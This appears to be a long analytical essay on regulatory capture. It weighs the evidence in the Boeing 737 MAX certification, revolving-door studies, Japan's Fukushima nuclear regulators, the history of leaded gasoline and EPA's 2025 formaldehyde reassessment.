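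The evidence for capture is strongest where FAA managers had the facts and overruled their engineers. In the lightning dispute, Boeing appealed for a particular decision and got it within a week, but the managers' reasoning is missing from the evidence. The decision was an ordinary disagreement if they thought the engineers were wrong, but a favor to Boeing against the public interest if they thought the engineers were right and gave way to protect the company's delivery schedule. One FAA employee wrote in June 2019 that managers were delegating a related safety assessment because the agency could not keep up with that schedule. This supports the second reading, but it is one employee's opinion.

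Weak, corrosive capture of some FAA decisions about Boeing is therefore plausible, although it does not explain the failure to understand MCAS. Comparing Boeing with other manufacturers would help test this, but the committee examined only Boeing's delegation program. If FAA managers overruled engineers just as often for companies with less political influence, the cause would more likely be the agency's general approach to certification. American airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, which suggests that delegation did not make certification useless.

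The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS and requires the FAA to approve the people they appoint as representatives. It also penalizes managers who interfere with those representatives. These changes better protect employees who speak up and make it riskier for a company to withhold information, much as Laffont and Tirole's remedies would.

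### Approving a design and approving an aircraft

The FAA issues two kinds of certificate. A type certificate approves a design, and an airworthiness certificate confirms that an individual aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. Reports that Boeing lost and regained the power to "certify its own planes" can be misleading because they don't distinguish between them. MCAS was a flaw in the design, so an inspector could have checked every MAX perfectly against that design and still approved it.

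The 737 MAX's approved design included an alert to warn pilots when the two angle sensors disagreed, but the alert did not work on more than 80 percent of the fleet. The alert was not classed as critical to safety, but an aircraft without a working one did not match its approved design. Boeing discovered the fault in August 2017, and an authorized representative agreed to wait until 2020 to fix it. Boeing had delivered about 200 MAX aircraft by the time of the first crash.

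The authority Boeing lost was to issue airworthiness certificates for individual aircraft. The FAA withdrew it for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, the latter because of production problems. In September 2025, the FAA let Boeing issue the certificates in alternating weeks. On July 17, 2026, it announced that Boeing could issue all of them from the following week (Shepardson, 2026, *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes*).

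The FAA's main reason was that it had found comparable production quality in the weeks when Boeing issued the certificates and the weeks when the FAA did. This is better evidence than a company's assurance, because the same factories were building the same models throughout. But Boeing knew who was issuing the certificates each week, and that good results would help it regain full authority. A better test would be for the FAA to reinspect, without warning, a random sample of aircraft that Boeing has certified. Even that would check only production, not whether Boeing's employees now tell the FAA about dangerous designs.

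## Shared careers and shared outlook between regulators and industry

An official can have all the facts and still side with the industry, as FAA managers did in the Boeing lightning dispute. Critics who doubt that these are honest disagreements often suspect that officials hope for a job in the industry or have come to share its outlook. The movement of people between a regulator and the firms it regulates is called the revolving door.

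### What a future job might do to an official

Officials are often suspected of going easy on companies that might hire them. In Laffont and Tirole's model, a later job is one way to reward an agency for its silence. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) explains why this may work better than a bribe. A bribe requires an explicit agreement, which a whistleblower can expose. When the reward is a job, officials only have to notice which of their former colleagues the industry hired, so there may be no agreement for investigators to find.

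An official who wants an industry job could also have reason to be strict. A law firm that defends companies against the government may want to hire the government lawyer who wins the most cases. Officials might also make rules more complicated than necessary, because companies will pay more for someone who understands complicated rules. Or the revolving door may simply help agencies recruit able people who would not accept a government salary for life, without distorting decisions.

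| Prediction | What the official does | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Leniency | Favors possible employers | An official treats a future employer better than other firms, and colleagues do not |
| Toughness | Shows skill by winning | Officials who leave for industry get harsher results than equally able colleagues who stay |
| Complexity | Makes rules harder to understand | Rules become more complicated where knowledge of them is worth more, without protecting the public better |
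| Expertise | Decides cases on their merits | Officials who leave decide cases as equally able colleagues do |

Suppose inspectors pass 80 percent of plants overall, but one inspector passes 90 percent of a company's plants and later joins that company. The company may just have safer plants. If other inspectors also pass 90 percent of them, the inspector's record shows no favoritism. If the others pass only 80 percent, the inspector may have been lenient in the hope of a job, or may have honestly admired the plants and joined the company for that reason. Researchers therefore look for changes in inspectors' job prospects that are unrelated to the quality of a company's work, such as those caused by a recession or a new law.

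The main statistical studies cover patents, securities, banks and government finance, so they apply to safety regulation only by analogy. The direct evidence on safety regulation is mostly individual cases, such as the Lake Charles inspector who checked a company's oil platforms while negotiating a job with it.

### Patents, securities fraud and banks

The best evidence of leniency comes from patent examiners, many of whom leave the government for law firms that file patent applications. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) studied just over one million American applications, 63 percent of which were granted. The patent office assigns applications roughly at random within each technical specialty, so examiners could not favor a firm by choosing its easiest cases.

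Examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 percent more patents to firms that later hired them, a difference of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points in the grant rate. The smallest estimate accounts for differences in how lenient examiners are and how good firms' applications are. These patents later received 21 to 27 percent fewer citations, which suggests that the examiners accepted weaker inventions.

Admiration for a future employer's work would not explain why patent examiners were also about 5 percentage points more likely to grant patents to other firms in that employer's ZIP code, where they might have looked for work too. Examiners who later left for firms also favored applicants near the colleges they had attended, while those who stayed in government did not. The leniency was greater in years when firms were hiring more. Tabakovic and Wollmann caution that none of this proves an explicit bargain,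 because a tacit understanding or a social norm would produce the same pattern.

In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) followed 336 trial lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American regulator of financial markets, who had worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. Later, 31 percent of the lawyers joined private law firms.

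SEC lawyers who left for firms specializing in defending SEC cases had been tougher while in government. Joining a firm at the 75th percentile for this work, rather than one with a typical amount, was associated with 28 percent higher damages in the lawyer's SEC cases, a 6.8 percent higher chance of criminal proceedings, and a 7.4 percent higher chance that the lawyer had charged the chief executive. Lawyers based in Washington and those who joined firms with many former SEC staff showed some signs of leniency, but only for some outcomes.

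The study covers only cases that the SEC had already decided to bring. A lawyer who wanted to please a prospective employer could help it more by not filing a case at all, and the SEC does not publish data on decisions not to file. The watchdog group POGO reports in *Revolving Regulators* that the SEC's inspector general found the revolving door appeared to have helped stave off enforcement in matters involving the investment bank Bear Stearns and the Stanford Ponzi scheme.

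The difference between patent examiners and SEC trial lawyers may come from what potential employers can see and what they value. An examiner who rejects an application makes more work for the applicant's law firm and may annoy it, while an SEC lawyer who wins at trial publicly shows a skill that defense firms can sell. Safety officials do both kinds of work. Approving a design or excusing a fault found in an inspection is closer to granting a patent, while prosecuting a company after an accident is closer to an SEC trial.

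Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected about 34,000 online résumés of current and former bank regulators. They found that more regulators left for banks when enforcement was strict, and that even more people joined the regulators. If officials traded leniency for jobs, fewer should have left in those periods. The researchers call their explanation "regulatory schooling", in which people learn the rules in government and then sell that knowledge.

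This is evidence against a simple exchange of leniency for jobs, but it does not show that regulators made rules complicated on purpose. Lucca and colleagues measured enforcement, not complexity, and banks in trouble with the government obviously need people who know its rules. They call their own test somewhat naive. They also found that regulators had growing trouble keeping staff. About 88 percent of people who joined a bank regulator in 1988 stayed at least three years, compared with 64 percent of those who joined two decades later.

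### Jobs that ministries arrange

In Japan, senior civil servants have long retired at around 60 into jobs at companies and other organizations, a practice called *amakudari*, or "descent from heaven." *How firms, bureaucrats, and ministries benefit from the revolving door* (Incerti, 2025) examined the first job each former official reported taking between 2009 and 2019. Roughly half went to for-profit companies, and the rest went to public corporations and nonprofits, many of which depend on government money.

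Companies that hired a former official received more government loans. The increase reached about 3 billion yen in the second and third years and disappeared by the fifth. Hires from the finance and economy ministries accounted for the effect. The overall result became statistically insignificant when Incerti matched companies on two earlier years instead of one. Share prices rose about 2 percent on the day newspapers reported that a top official was joining a company's staff, but not when the official became a director.

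American researchers usually assume that companies create the demand for former officials. Japanese ministries also want to find jobs for their retiring staff, because the prospect of a good later job helps them recruit people on low salaries and the former officials give them contacts throughout the economy. A ministry might therefore avoid offending an industry even if none of the officials handling a case expects to work there. The study measures loans, contracts and share prices, so it cannot show whether these incentives make safety officials lenient.

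In the newest work, a theoretical paper titled *A Regulator's Career Option*, Charles-Cadogan (2026) compares the prospect of an industry job to a stock option, because officials can take the job if it becomes valuable and ignore it otherwise. Suppose an official would earn $2 million by staying in government, or shares worth 0.1 percent of a company by joining it. If the company is certain to be worth $2 billion, the official gains nothing by moving. If it is equally likely to be worth $1 billion or $3 billion, the official can stay in government if it is worth $1 billion and gain $1 million by moving if it is worth $3 billion. The option is then worth $500,000 on average, even though the company's expected value is still $2 billion.

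An official in this position would benefit from letting a company take more risk. The paper illustrates this with assumed numbers and does not estimate how often it happens. This incentive matters most where former officials receive shares or similar pay, and much less for a safety inspector who moves to an ordinary salaried job.

### What cooling-off periods do and cost

A cooling-off period temporarily limits what former officials may do after leaving government. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Service and the "Revolving Door" in Cabinet Departments* describes the main American rules. Former officials may never represent a private party on a specific matter they worked on in government, and for two years this ban extends to a broader range of issues. For one year, senior officials also may not contact their old agency on behalf of a client.

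The one-year ban on contacting former colleagues after leaving an agency applies only to officials whose base pay reached a threshold, which was $172,400 in 2021. In *Closing the Revolving Door*, Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023) used this threshold to study how much officials value industry jobs. In the payroll records of 22 million federal employees, they found unusually many people paid just below the threshold at 33 agencies. They estimate that 49 percent of staff at these agencies gave up pay to stay under it, by an average of $6,400.

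The SEC was a natural experiment because the one-year rule did not apply to its staff until 2014. Only then did salaries begin to cluster below the threshold. Enforcement activity also increased among SEC attorneys above the threshold, who had fewer outside opportunities. This supports the leniency prediction, although deHaan and colleagues found that lawyers at the same agency were tougher. Both results could be right, because a lawyer who hopes to leave might start fewer cases but fight harder in the ones that go to court.

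Kalmenovitz and colleagues also found that the agencies where pay clustered issued fewer rules and required less paperwork, but those agencies differ from others in many ways. The SEC comparison is stronger evidence because it is made within one agency.

They estimate that extending the ban to two years would reduce leniency by 0.5 percent and the number of people willing to work in government by 0.13 percent. Abolishing it would increase leniency by 1.7 percent and recruitment by 0.2 percent. The effects are small partly because officials can keep their pay below the threshold for the ban, and a longer ban would give them more reason to do so. In *Sorting for K Street*, Wirsching found the same behavior among congressional staff after a 2007 law imposed a one-year ban on higher-paid employees. A rule based on an official's duties instead of salary would be harder to avoid.

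A ban on contacting the agency also leaves former officials free to help industry in other ways. A former SEC attorney who may not call the agency may still tell a colleague what to say. Relatively few officials become lobbyists anyway. *Foot Out the Door* found that about 6.5 percent did so in a group of departing officials that included political appointees and senior civil servants under Presidents Bush and Obama. Banning industry jobs altogether would prevent this indirect help too, but it would hurt recruitment most in technical fields where the industry is the main alternative employer. A nuclear engineer barred from ever returning to a power company might not join the regulator at all.

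### Cultural capture

Officials who never want to leave government can still come to think like the industry. The law professor James Kwak, writing about financial regulation before the 2008 crisis, described three ways this can happen:

- *Identity.* Regulators are more likely to accept the views of people they see as belonging to their own group. An inspector who trained as a pilot may think of pilots as "us" and of passenger groups as outsiders.
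- *Status.* They are more likely to accept the views of people they consider more successful, expert or important.
- *Relationships.* They are more likely to accept the views of people they know and will meet again, partly because it is unpleasant to disappoint them.

Shared careers and a shared outlook with industry influence regulators most when a question is complicated and the evidence does not settle it. Officials can be influenced this way while sincerely believing they are serving the public.

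ProMarket describes how relationships could affect the SEC. SEC lawyers deal constantly with the lawyers who defend companies, and many later join them. They rarely meet the lawyers who sue companies for investors, even when both are pursuing the same company, so they hear a great deal of criticism of investor lawsuits and little in their favor. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, call the research on departing SEC enforcement staff inconclusive. They are concerned that the revolving door exposes the heads of SEC divisions to cultural bias, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025).

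Ordinary persuasion can easily be mistaken for cultural capture. Regulators who regularly talk to engineers should learn from them, and some industry arguments are right. The difference is whether the same argument would have persuaded regulators if someone else had made it. A researcher could test this by giving officials identical memos about a safety rule, half under a trade association's name and half under a consumer group's. If officials found the trade association's memo more convincing, that would suggest the source had influenced their judgment. But they might reasonably trust the trade association more on technical facts, so the memo would have to contain evidence they could check themselves.

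Cultural capture can meet Carpenter and Moss's requirement of intent, but it often doesn't. If a trade association pays for inspectors' training and its records show that it aims to make them less willing to report violations, the industry has both acted and intended the result. When inspectors and plant managers have lived in the same small town for 20 years, the influence may be just as strong even though nobody planned it. An agency could reduce the influence in either case by rotating inspectors between districts or making sure they hear from workers and residents.

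### What the parliamentary commission meant by collusion

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on Japan's northeast coast. A tsunami about 14 to 15 meters high then flooded the plant and disabled most of its backup power. Three reactors lost cooling and melted down, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes. The plant belonged to the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO).

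Japan's parliament, the National Diet, appointed an independent commission with legal power to demand documents. Its July 2012 report, *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission*, called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO.

Japan had two nuclear safety regulators. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) supervised the plants and belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which promoted nuclear power. The Nuclear Safety Commission (NSC), in the Cabinet Office, wrote safety guidelines and checked NISA's work. The power companies dealt with both largely through their trade association, the Federation of Electric Power Companies.

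The parliamentary commission used "collusion" to mean that the regulators and the companies both wanted to keep reactors running, and repeatedly avoided or postponed anything that threatened this. It did not mean bribery. Both had assured the public that the plants were safe. A strict new rule would have implied that they had been wrong, and might have helped opponents who were suing to close reactors. The commission described the relationship as a typical example of regulatory capture.

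### Tsunamis and loss of power

From 2006, NISA and TEPCO knew that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. A study that year found that a 14-meter wave would cut off all power at one of the plant's reactors. The National Diet of Japan reports that NISA knew TEPCO had taken no measures against this risk but gave it no specific instructions to take any.

In 2008, TEPCO staff used a government assessment of earthquake risks to calculate that a tsunami could reach 15.7 meters, compared with the roughly 6 meters the company was prepared for. Managers asked for further study instead of building defenses, and gave NISA the figure only on March 7, 2011. The regulator's dependence on the company for information therefore explains part of the failure, as it did with the 737 MAX. But NISA already knew what a large wave could do, and it could have required waterproof backup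 power without knowing exactly how likely such a wave was.

The most damaging evidence comes from the early 1990s, when the NSC considered whether plants had to be able to survive a long loss of all alternating-current power. It told the power companies that they did not need to plan for this, then asked them to write the justification for its decision. The parliamentary commission had to use its legal powers to get the documents. It is harder to find an innocent reason for asking the companies to write the justification than for the decision itself, since a regulator could honestly think that a long power failure was very unlikely.

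TEPCO also opposed new safety rules through the trade association and drew out negotiations with regulators, because the rules might have interrupted operations or weakened its position in lawsuits. Measures against severe accidents remained voluntary. After new earthquake guidelines in 2006, NISA asked companies to check their existing plants but left any reinforcement up to the companies. TEPCO did not plan to finish its review of Fukushima Daiichi until January 2016, and had not made the necessary reinforcements to the three reactors that melted down.

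One of the commission's examples is hard to attribute to industry pressure. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States ordered nuclear plants to prepare for losing large parts of their equipment. NISA learned of these measures, which the commission thought might have prevented the accident, but did not pass them on to the companies, so TEPCO had no requirement to oppose. NISA's inaction looks more like complacency, or a shared belief that such an accident could not happen in Japan.

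### Retired officials at the power companies

Incerti notes that scholars and government reports have blamed *amakudari* for several Japanese disasters, including Fukushima. METI announced in May 2011 that 68 of its former officials had taken jobs at 12 power companies over the previous 50 years. One of them, Toru Ishida, headed the ministry's energy agency until 2010, became an adviser to TEPCO in January 2011, and resigned after the accident.

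These jobs are weaker evidence than the NSC documents. The whole industry hired only one or two officials a year, and nobody has linked a particular job to a particular safety decision. Ishida had worked on energy policy, not plant inspections, and he joined TEPCO too late for his job to explain how regulators had treated the company earlier. The jobs could still have mattered by giving the ministry as a whole a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. Incerti found that from 2009 to 2019 power companies hired mainly from the infrastructure and transport ministry, but most of those years came after the accident, when hiring from METI would have attracted criticism.

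Kwak's explanation fits the evidence from Fukushima better than the idea that officials traded leniency for jobs. Officials and power companies had spent decades building the same industry, the companies had more technical experts, and both sides publicly defended the plants' safety. Kwak's explanation also differs from that of Kiyoshi Kurokawa, the parliamentary commission's chair, who blamed Japanese culture in general when he called the disaster "Made in Japan" in the English edition of the commission's report. If obedience and group loyalty were enough to explain the disaster, all Japanese safety regulation should have failed in much the same way.

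### Was the mixed mission to blame?

Carrigan attributed the Minerals Management Service's leniency mainly to what elected officials wanted, not to the agency's conflicting duties. His work is a reason to doubt the view, held by many people, that NISA's place inside a ministry that promoted nuclear power was to blame.

The NSC was outside METI and had no duty to promote nuclear power, yet it asked the companies to justify its own leniency, so separation from the ministry was not enough to prevent industry influence. The Japanese case also partly supports Carrigan's political explanation. In 2010 the government planned to build at least 14 more reactors by 2030, so a regulator that closed plants would have opposed national policy as well as TEPCO.

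However, the evidence for corrosive capture, particularly the evidence of industry action, is stronger for Japan's nuclear regulators than for the Minerals Management Service. A reasonable standard for the public interest is that a plant should withstand foreseeable hazards when the protection costs much less than the expected harm. Japan's regulators repeatedly fell short of that standard on power loss, earthquakes and severe accidents. The power companies lobbied against stricter rules, and the commission found that they did so because they wanted to avoid shutdowns and lawsuits. It is uncertain how much stricter the rules would have been without that lobbying, since the government was itself enthusiastic about nuclear power.

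Evidence of capture does not establish that capture caused the meltdowns. In June 2022 Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the state did not have to compensate evacuees. The majority reasoned that the tsunami was much larger than experts had forecast and came from a wider range of directions, so a seawall designed for the forecast would probably not have stopped it. One judge dissented. The ruling is a fair objection to the claim that a seawall would have prevented the disaster, but waterproof rooms and emergency power might have limited the damage even if the seawall failed.

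### Japan's new regulator

In September 2012 Japan replaced both regulators with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, an independent commission attached to the environment ministry. Its 2013 standards require stronger protection against tsunamis and power loss at both existing and new reactors. A "no-return rule" was meant to stop its staff from going back to ministries that promote nuclear power.

The reform seems to have had some effect, although most of the authority's first employees came from NISA and Carrigan found that dividing the American Minerals Management Service changed little. Japan had 54 reactors before the accident, and only 14 had restarted by the end of 2025. In November 2024 the authority rejected a reactor for the first time, at the Tsuruga plant, because it could not rule out an active fault underneath. Slow approvals do not prove that a regulator protects the public well,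 but they are hard to reconcile with the old policy of never stopping a reactor.

The separation from METI has weakened in one respect. The 2012 reforms limited reactors to 40 years of operation, with one possible 20-year extension. A 2023 law allows them to run longer by not counting some of the time they spent shut down, and lets METI decide on extensions. The authority must still approve the safety of old reactors. Its five commissioners normally decide by consensus, but one, the geologist Akira Ishiwatari, voted against the change because he saw no new scientific reason for it.

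The authority also still depends on what companies tell it. In January 2026 Chubu Electric Power admitted that it might have improperly selected the earthquake data it had submitted for its Hamaoka plant, and the authority stopped its review of the plant's reactors.

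## How firms weaken or delay safety rules

Before the Fukushima accident, Japan's power companies kept severe-accident measures voluntary partly by drawing out negotiations with their regulators. Delay is a common means of corrosive capture, in which firms weaken rules or their enforcement. Carpenter and Moss suggest that firms can unite more easily behind weaker rules, which lower costs for all of them, than behind entry barriers, which help some firms and hurt others. The main methods of weakening or delaying rules all also have legitimate uses.

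### More proof and later deadlines

Firms can delay a rule by asking the regulator to wait for better evidence. Suppose a chemical has a 50 percent chance of causing $100 million of harm a year, controls would cost firms $20 million a year, and a five-year study would determine whether the chemical is harmful. If the regulator waits for the study, firms save $100 million, but the public bears an expected $250 million of harm. Firms gain from the delay even if they are sure the study will find harm.

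If the chance of harm were only 10 percent, waiting would be sensible, because the expected harm of $10 million a year would be less than the cost of controls. A request for more proof is more suspicious when the firm will not say what evidence would change its mind, or asks for something new each time it is given evidence.

Firms can also seek more time after a rule is final. Borst (2026), in *EPA pushes back safety requirements for 2 chemicals*, reported that EPA had postponed worker-protection deadlines, giving companies longer to install air monitoring and safety devices. An extension is reasonable if companies cannot get the equipment in time, but the case for one is weaker if similar plants have already installed it.

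### Paying for research

Companies have to test their own products, and a study they fund can still be correct. Who funds a study matters less than whether the funder controls what scientists publish and whether anyone else can afford to check the results. In ordinary scientific dissent, researchers publish their methods, and other scientists can refute their claims.

In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter also describe how an industry can influence an agency indirectly, by influencing a profession that the agency relies on for expertise. Officials can then follow the experts' advice in good faith and still reach the conclusion the industry wanted.

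### Threats against officials

Most theories of capture concern rewards, but *Capture by Threat* (Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2003) models groups that punish politicians. In the model, a politician who faces no such group always chooses good policies to win re-election. When a group can harass the politician, even an honest and able one may adopt bad policies or put off reforms.

Suppose doing the right thing is worth $50,000 to an official. A company would have to pay more than that each time it bribed the official. It could instead threaten a lawsuit and a smear campaign that would cost the official $60,000 and the company $20,000. If the official gives in, the company pays nothing. The threat works only if the official believes the company would spend the $20,000, which is more likely if the company deals with many officials and wants a reputation for carrying out its threats.

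*Plata o Plomo?* ("Silver or Lead?"; Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) analyzes bribes and threats together. It finds that punishing officials makes public office less rewarding, which discourages able people from seeking it.

Suing an agency is not in itself retaliation. The textile companies that challenged the cotton dust standard raised a real legal question, which the court settled. A lawsuit is closer to a threat when a company files a weak case because the agency cannot afford to defend it, or sues officials personally.

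### Smaller budgets and federal override

Cutting an enforcement budget can weaken a rule even if its text stays the same. Suppose a plant saves $30,000 a year by not running its required ventilation, and the fine is $100,000. If inspectors have a 40 percent chance of catching the plant each year, the expected fine is $40,000, which is more than the plant saves. If budget cuts reduce that chance to 20 percent, the expected fine falls to $20,000, and the plant can expect to come out $10,000 ahead by breaking the rule.

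An elected government may also openly choose to spend less. *EPA Leadership Strip the Agency of Its Ability to Protect Us* (Minovi, 2026) criticizes EPA's March 2025 plan to eliminate its research office. EPA (2026) answered similar criticism by saying that research remained a top priority and pointing to a new science office. The plan alone provides little evidence about industry influence.

The news organization ProPublica reports that the chemical industry wanted EPA to sideline its Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS), a program that estimates how toxic chemicals are. It also reports that only eight of the 55 scientists who had worked on the program's recent assessments kept their jobs after a reorganization.

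A federal agency can also override stricter state rules. Carpenter and Moss cite two bank regulators that exempted federally chartered lenders from state mortgage laws in the 1990s and early 2000s. A national standard can serve a good purpose by saving companies from following 50 different rules. An override is more suspicious when the agency imposes it without a clear decision by Congress and doesn't replace the state rules with comparable protection.

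### Leaded gasoline and the burden of proof

In 1921, researchers at General Motors found that tetraethyl lead prevents engine knock, the badly timed burning of fuel that wastes power. General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey formed the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation to sell it. In October 1924, five workers died and dozens fell ill at a Standard Oil plant that made the additive. New York City and several other places banned leaded gasoline.

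General Motors was already paying the federal Bureau of Mines to test exhaust from leaded gasoline on animals when workers making the lead additive died in 1924. The historians David Rosner and Gerald Markowitz found that the agreement let the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, review and approve the bureau's papers before publication. Soon after the deaths, the bureau reported that the public was in little danger.

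Surgeon General Hugh Cumming held a one-day conference on leaded gasoline on May 20, 1925. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, feared that lead would build up so gradually that the fuel would be in use almost everywhere before anyone noticed the harm. Robert Kehoe, a physician who worked for Ethyl, replied that the country should not discard such a useful product on the basis of opinions. He promised that the companies would stop selling it if anyone showed an actual danger to the public.

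Cumming's expert committee then studied 252 men in Ohio, including drivers and garage workers. In January 1926 it reported that there were no good grounds for a ban. But it warned that a few months of study could not rule out slow poisoning, and urged the government to keep investigating as more people used the fuel. The government left that work to industry. Ethyl, General Motors and DuPont paid for Kehoe's laboratory at the University of Cincinnati, which dominated American research on the subject for about 40 years.

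Kehoe reasoned that everyone takes in some lead from food and water, and that the body excretes about as much as it absorbs, so the amount levels off. He believed that poisoning occurred only above about 80 micrograms per deciliter of blood, and most people were far below that. His experiments did show that the body excretes lead. But he was looking for obvious poisoning, mostly in adult men, and would have missed slight damage to children's brains. Under his rule, critics had to prove harm, while the companies selling the product paid for most of the research that might have found it.

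The main challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology who had worked out the age of the Earth. Lead from the environment kept contaminating his samples. In *Contaminated and Natural Lead Environments of Man* (1965), he estimated that Americans' bodies held about 100 times the natural amount of lead. Patterson argued that Kehoe had shown only that such levels were typical and had mistaken this for proof that they were natural. Patterson and his colleagues later found that lead in Greenland's snow had risen about 200-fold since 800 BC, most steeply after 1940.

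Kehoe reviewed Patterson's 1965 article on lead for the journal and recommended publishing it, partly so that readers could see its faults. That was legitimate dissent, but Patterson's later treatment is more troubling. The Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute stopped funding his research, and a National Research Council panel on airborne lead did not include him. The timing suggests retaliation but does not prove it.

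### How the limits came about

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required sharp cuts in exhaust pollution. Carmakers planned to achieve them with catalytic converters, but lead ruins the converters. General Motors, which had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, therefore needed unleaded fuel. The EPA required larger gas stations to offer it from July 1974.

That rule protected the converters in new cars, but older cars could go on burning leaded fuel. In late 1973, after the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, had sued over the delay, EPA issued a second rule that reduced the lead in gasoline generally to protect health. Ethyl and other companies challenged the rule and won at first. In March 1976 the full appeals court upheld it by five votes to four, and held that EPA could act on a significant risk without the proof of actual harm that Kehoe's standard had required.

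The Reagan administration considered relaxing the limits on lead in gasoline in 1982. By then a national survey had found that average blood lead fell 37 percent between 1976 and 1980, from 14.6 to 9.2 micrograms per deciliter, closely following the decline in gasoline lead. EPA tightened the limits instead. In 1985 it ordered a cut from 1.1 grams of lead per leaded gallon to 0.1 grams by January 1986. It estimated that the benefits would be about three times the cost to refiners, even without counting lower blood pressure in adults. Average blood lead fell 78 percent between the late 1970s and 1988–91, although manufacturers had also stopped using lead solder in most food cans. A ban on leaded fuel for road vehicles took effect in 1996.

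Stigler's theory can explain the first rule, because a powerful industry wanted unleaded fuel. It explains the second less well, because that rule mainly benefited children and imposed costs on refiners and additive makers. The companies' influence was therefore not permanent, but overcoming it took half a century. It might have taken longer if Patterson had depended on Ethyl's money, if Congress had not given EPA power over fuel additives, or if one more judge had sided with the industry.

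### Was leaded gasoline a case of capture?

To serve the public interest, the government should keep checking for harm when millions of people are about to breathe a new source of a known poison, especially if monitoring costs little compared with the possible damage. The 1926 committee recommended much the same thing, so this standard does not rely on hindsight.

The government fell short of this standard for decades, which meant *a shift away from the public interest*. In 1959 the Public Health Service accepted more lead in gasoline, though it regretted not having done the studies the committee had recommended.

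Ethyl's right to approve the Bureau of Mines papers is strong evidence that it meant to control what the public learned. Its funding of Kehoe's laboratory is weaker evidence, since Kehoe may have sincerely believed his conclusions. It is also uncertain how much the companies caused the government's inaction, because the Public Health Service had no power to ban leaded gasoline in 1925 and might have neglected the research anyway. Corrosive capture of the research behind the policy is well supported, but capture of the Public Health Service as a whole is less certain.

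### What changed in the formaldehyde assessment

Manufacturers use formaldehyde in glues, plastics and wood products. Breathing it irritates the eyes and nose, and long exposure to high enough levels can cause cancer. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, EPA must decide, without considering costs, whether a chemical presents an unreasonable risk. If it does, EPA must issue a rule to remove that risk. EPA completed its evaluation of formaldehyde in the last weeks of the Biden administration. In December 2025, under President Trump, EPA's *Formaldehyde; Updated Draft Risk Calculation Memorandum* (2025) proposed revising that evaluation.

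| | December 2024 evaluation | December 2025 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level, from studies of volunteers | 0.5 parts per million (ppm) | 0.3 ppm |
| Safety factor for differences between people | 3 | 1 |
| Resulting level for short exposures | 0.17 ppm | 0.3 ppm |
| Long-term effects, including cancer | Separate IRIS values | Covered by the 0.3 ppm level |
| Overall finding | Unreasonable risk | Unreasonable risk |

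The proposal starts from a lower level than the 2024 evaluation but applies a smaller safety factor, so the resulting level is 1.8 times as high. A worker who briefly breathes 0.2 ppm would count as at risk under the 2024 evaluation but not under the proposal.

EPA has proposed to stop counting inhaled formaldehyde toward the risk to workers in five of 58 uses. It would still count skin contact, so all five would remain subject to regulation. ProPublica described a broader change, reporting that EPA was reversing its finding of unreasonable risk in those five uses.

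### The scientific case for a threshold

EPA has long assumed that chemicals that cause cancer by damaging DNA have no safe level. Under this "linear" approach, halving exposure halves the added risk. EPA now argues that formaldehyde acts where it touches the body and causes cancer only after repeatedly injuring cells in the nose. Irritation starts at lower concentrations than this injury. In rats, long-term exposure to about 1 ppm did not increase cell growth in the nose. If EPA is right, preventing irritation should also prevent cancer.

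This argument has respectable support. EPA cites the World Health Organization, which called a threshold approach appropriate, and Health Canada, which considered the cancer risk negligible at levels too low to cause irritation. EPA also quotes its Science Advisory Committee on Chemicals, which wrote that the IRIS cancer estimate "should not be used" for this purpose. However, some other passages it quotes describe only what "many" members thought or what most of the information presented supported. By contrast, Perkins (2026) reports in *Trump EPA relied on industry science to weaken formaldehyde cancer rules* that the committee concluded that any exposure increases cancer risk.

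The National Academies supported EPA's earlier decision to reject a threshold, according to ProPublica. EPA replies that the academies' panel did not do its own hazard assessment.

The choice of 0.3 ppm is easier to question. EPA writes that none of its four main studies of volunteers found effects from constant exposure at or below 0.5 ppm. But its own summary of the 1983 study lists discomfort at 0.24 and 0.4 ppm after the first two hours. In another of the studies, sensitive volunteers reported more irritation at 0.3 ppm with short peaks of 0.6 ppm. A safety factor of 1 leaves no extra margin for people more sensitive than the volunteers. One advisory board considered such a margin unnecessary for irritation. The chemicals committee suggested a factor of either 1 or 3, so the 2024 evaluation was also within its advice.

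EPA's *Risk Evaluation for Formaldehyde* states that the proposal needs no further peer review because it follows reviewers' recommendations. But the review panels made those recommendations in 2023 and 2024, before EPA proposed the new level.

### The officials and the documents

Nancy Beck, who runs EPA's chemical safety office, and her deputy, Lynn Dekleva, both used to work for the American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade association. In 2022, while at the council, Dekleva wrote to EPA in favor of the threshold approach. Beck signed off on the memo describing the 2025 changes.

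The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How EPA ethics officials cleared former industry insiders for regulatory roles* (2026) reports that EPA's ethics office approved both women's work on chemical regulation. Federal rules restrict new officials' work on matters directly involving a former employer, but the ethics office interprets them as allowing work on general policy. An agency spokesperson said that Administrator Lee Zeldin made the formaldehyde decision and that the new method can produce limits that are "more protective, not less." The claim about limits is hard to reconcile with EPA's own figures for short exposures.

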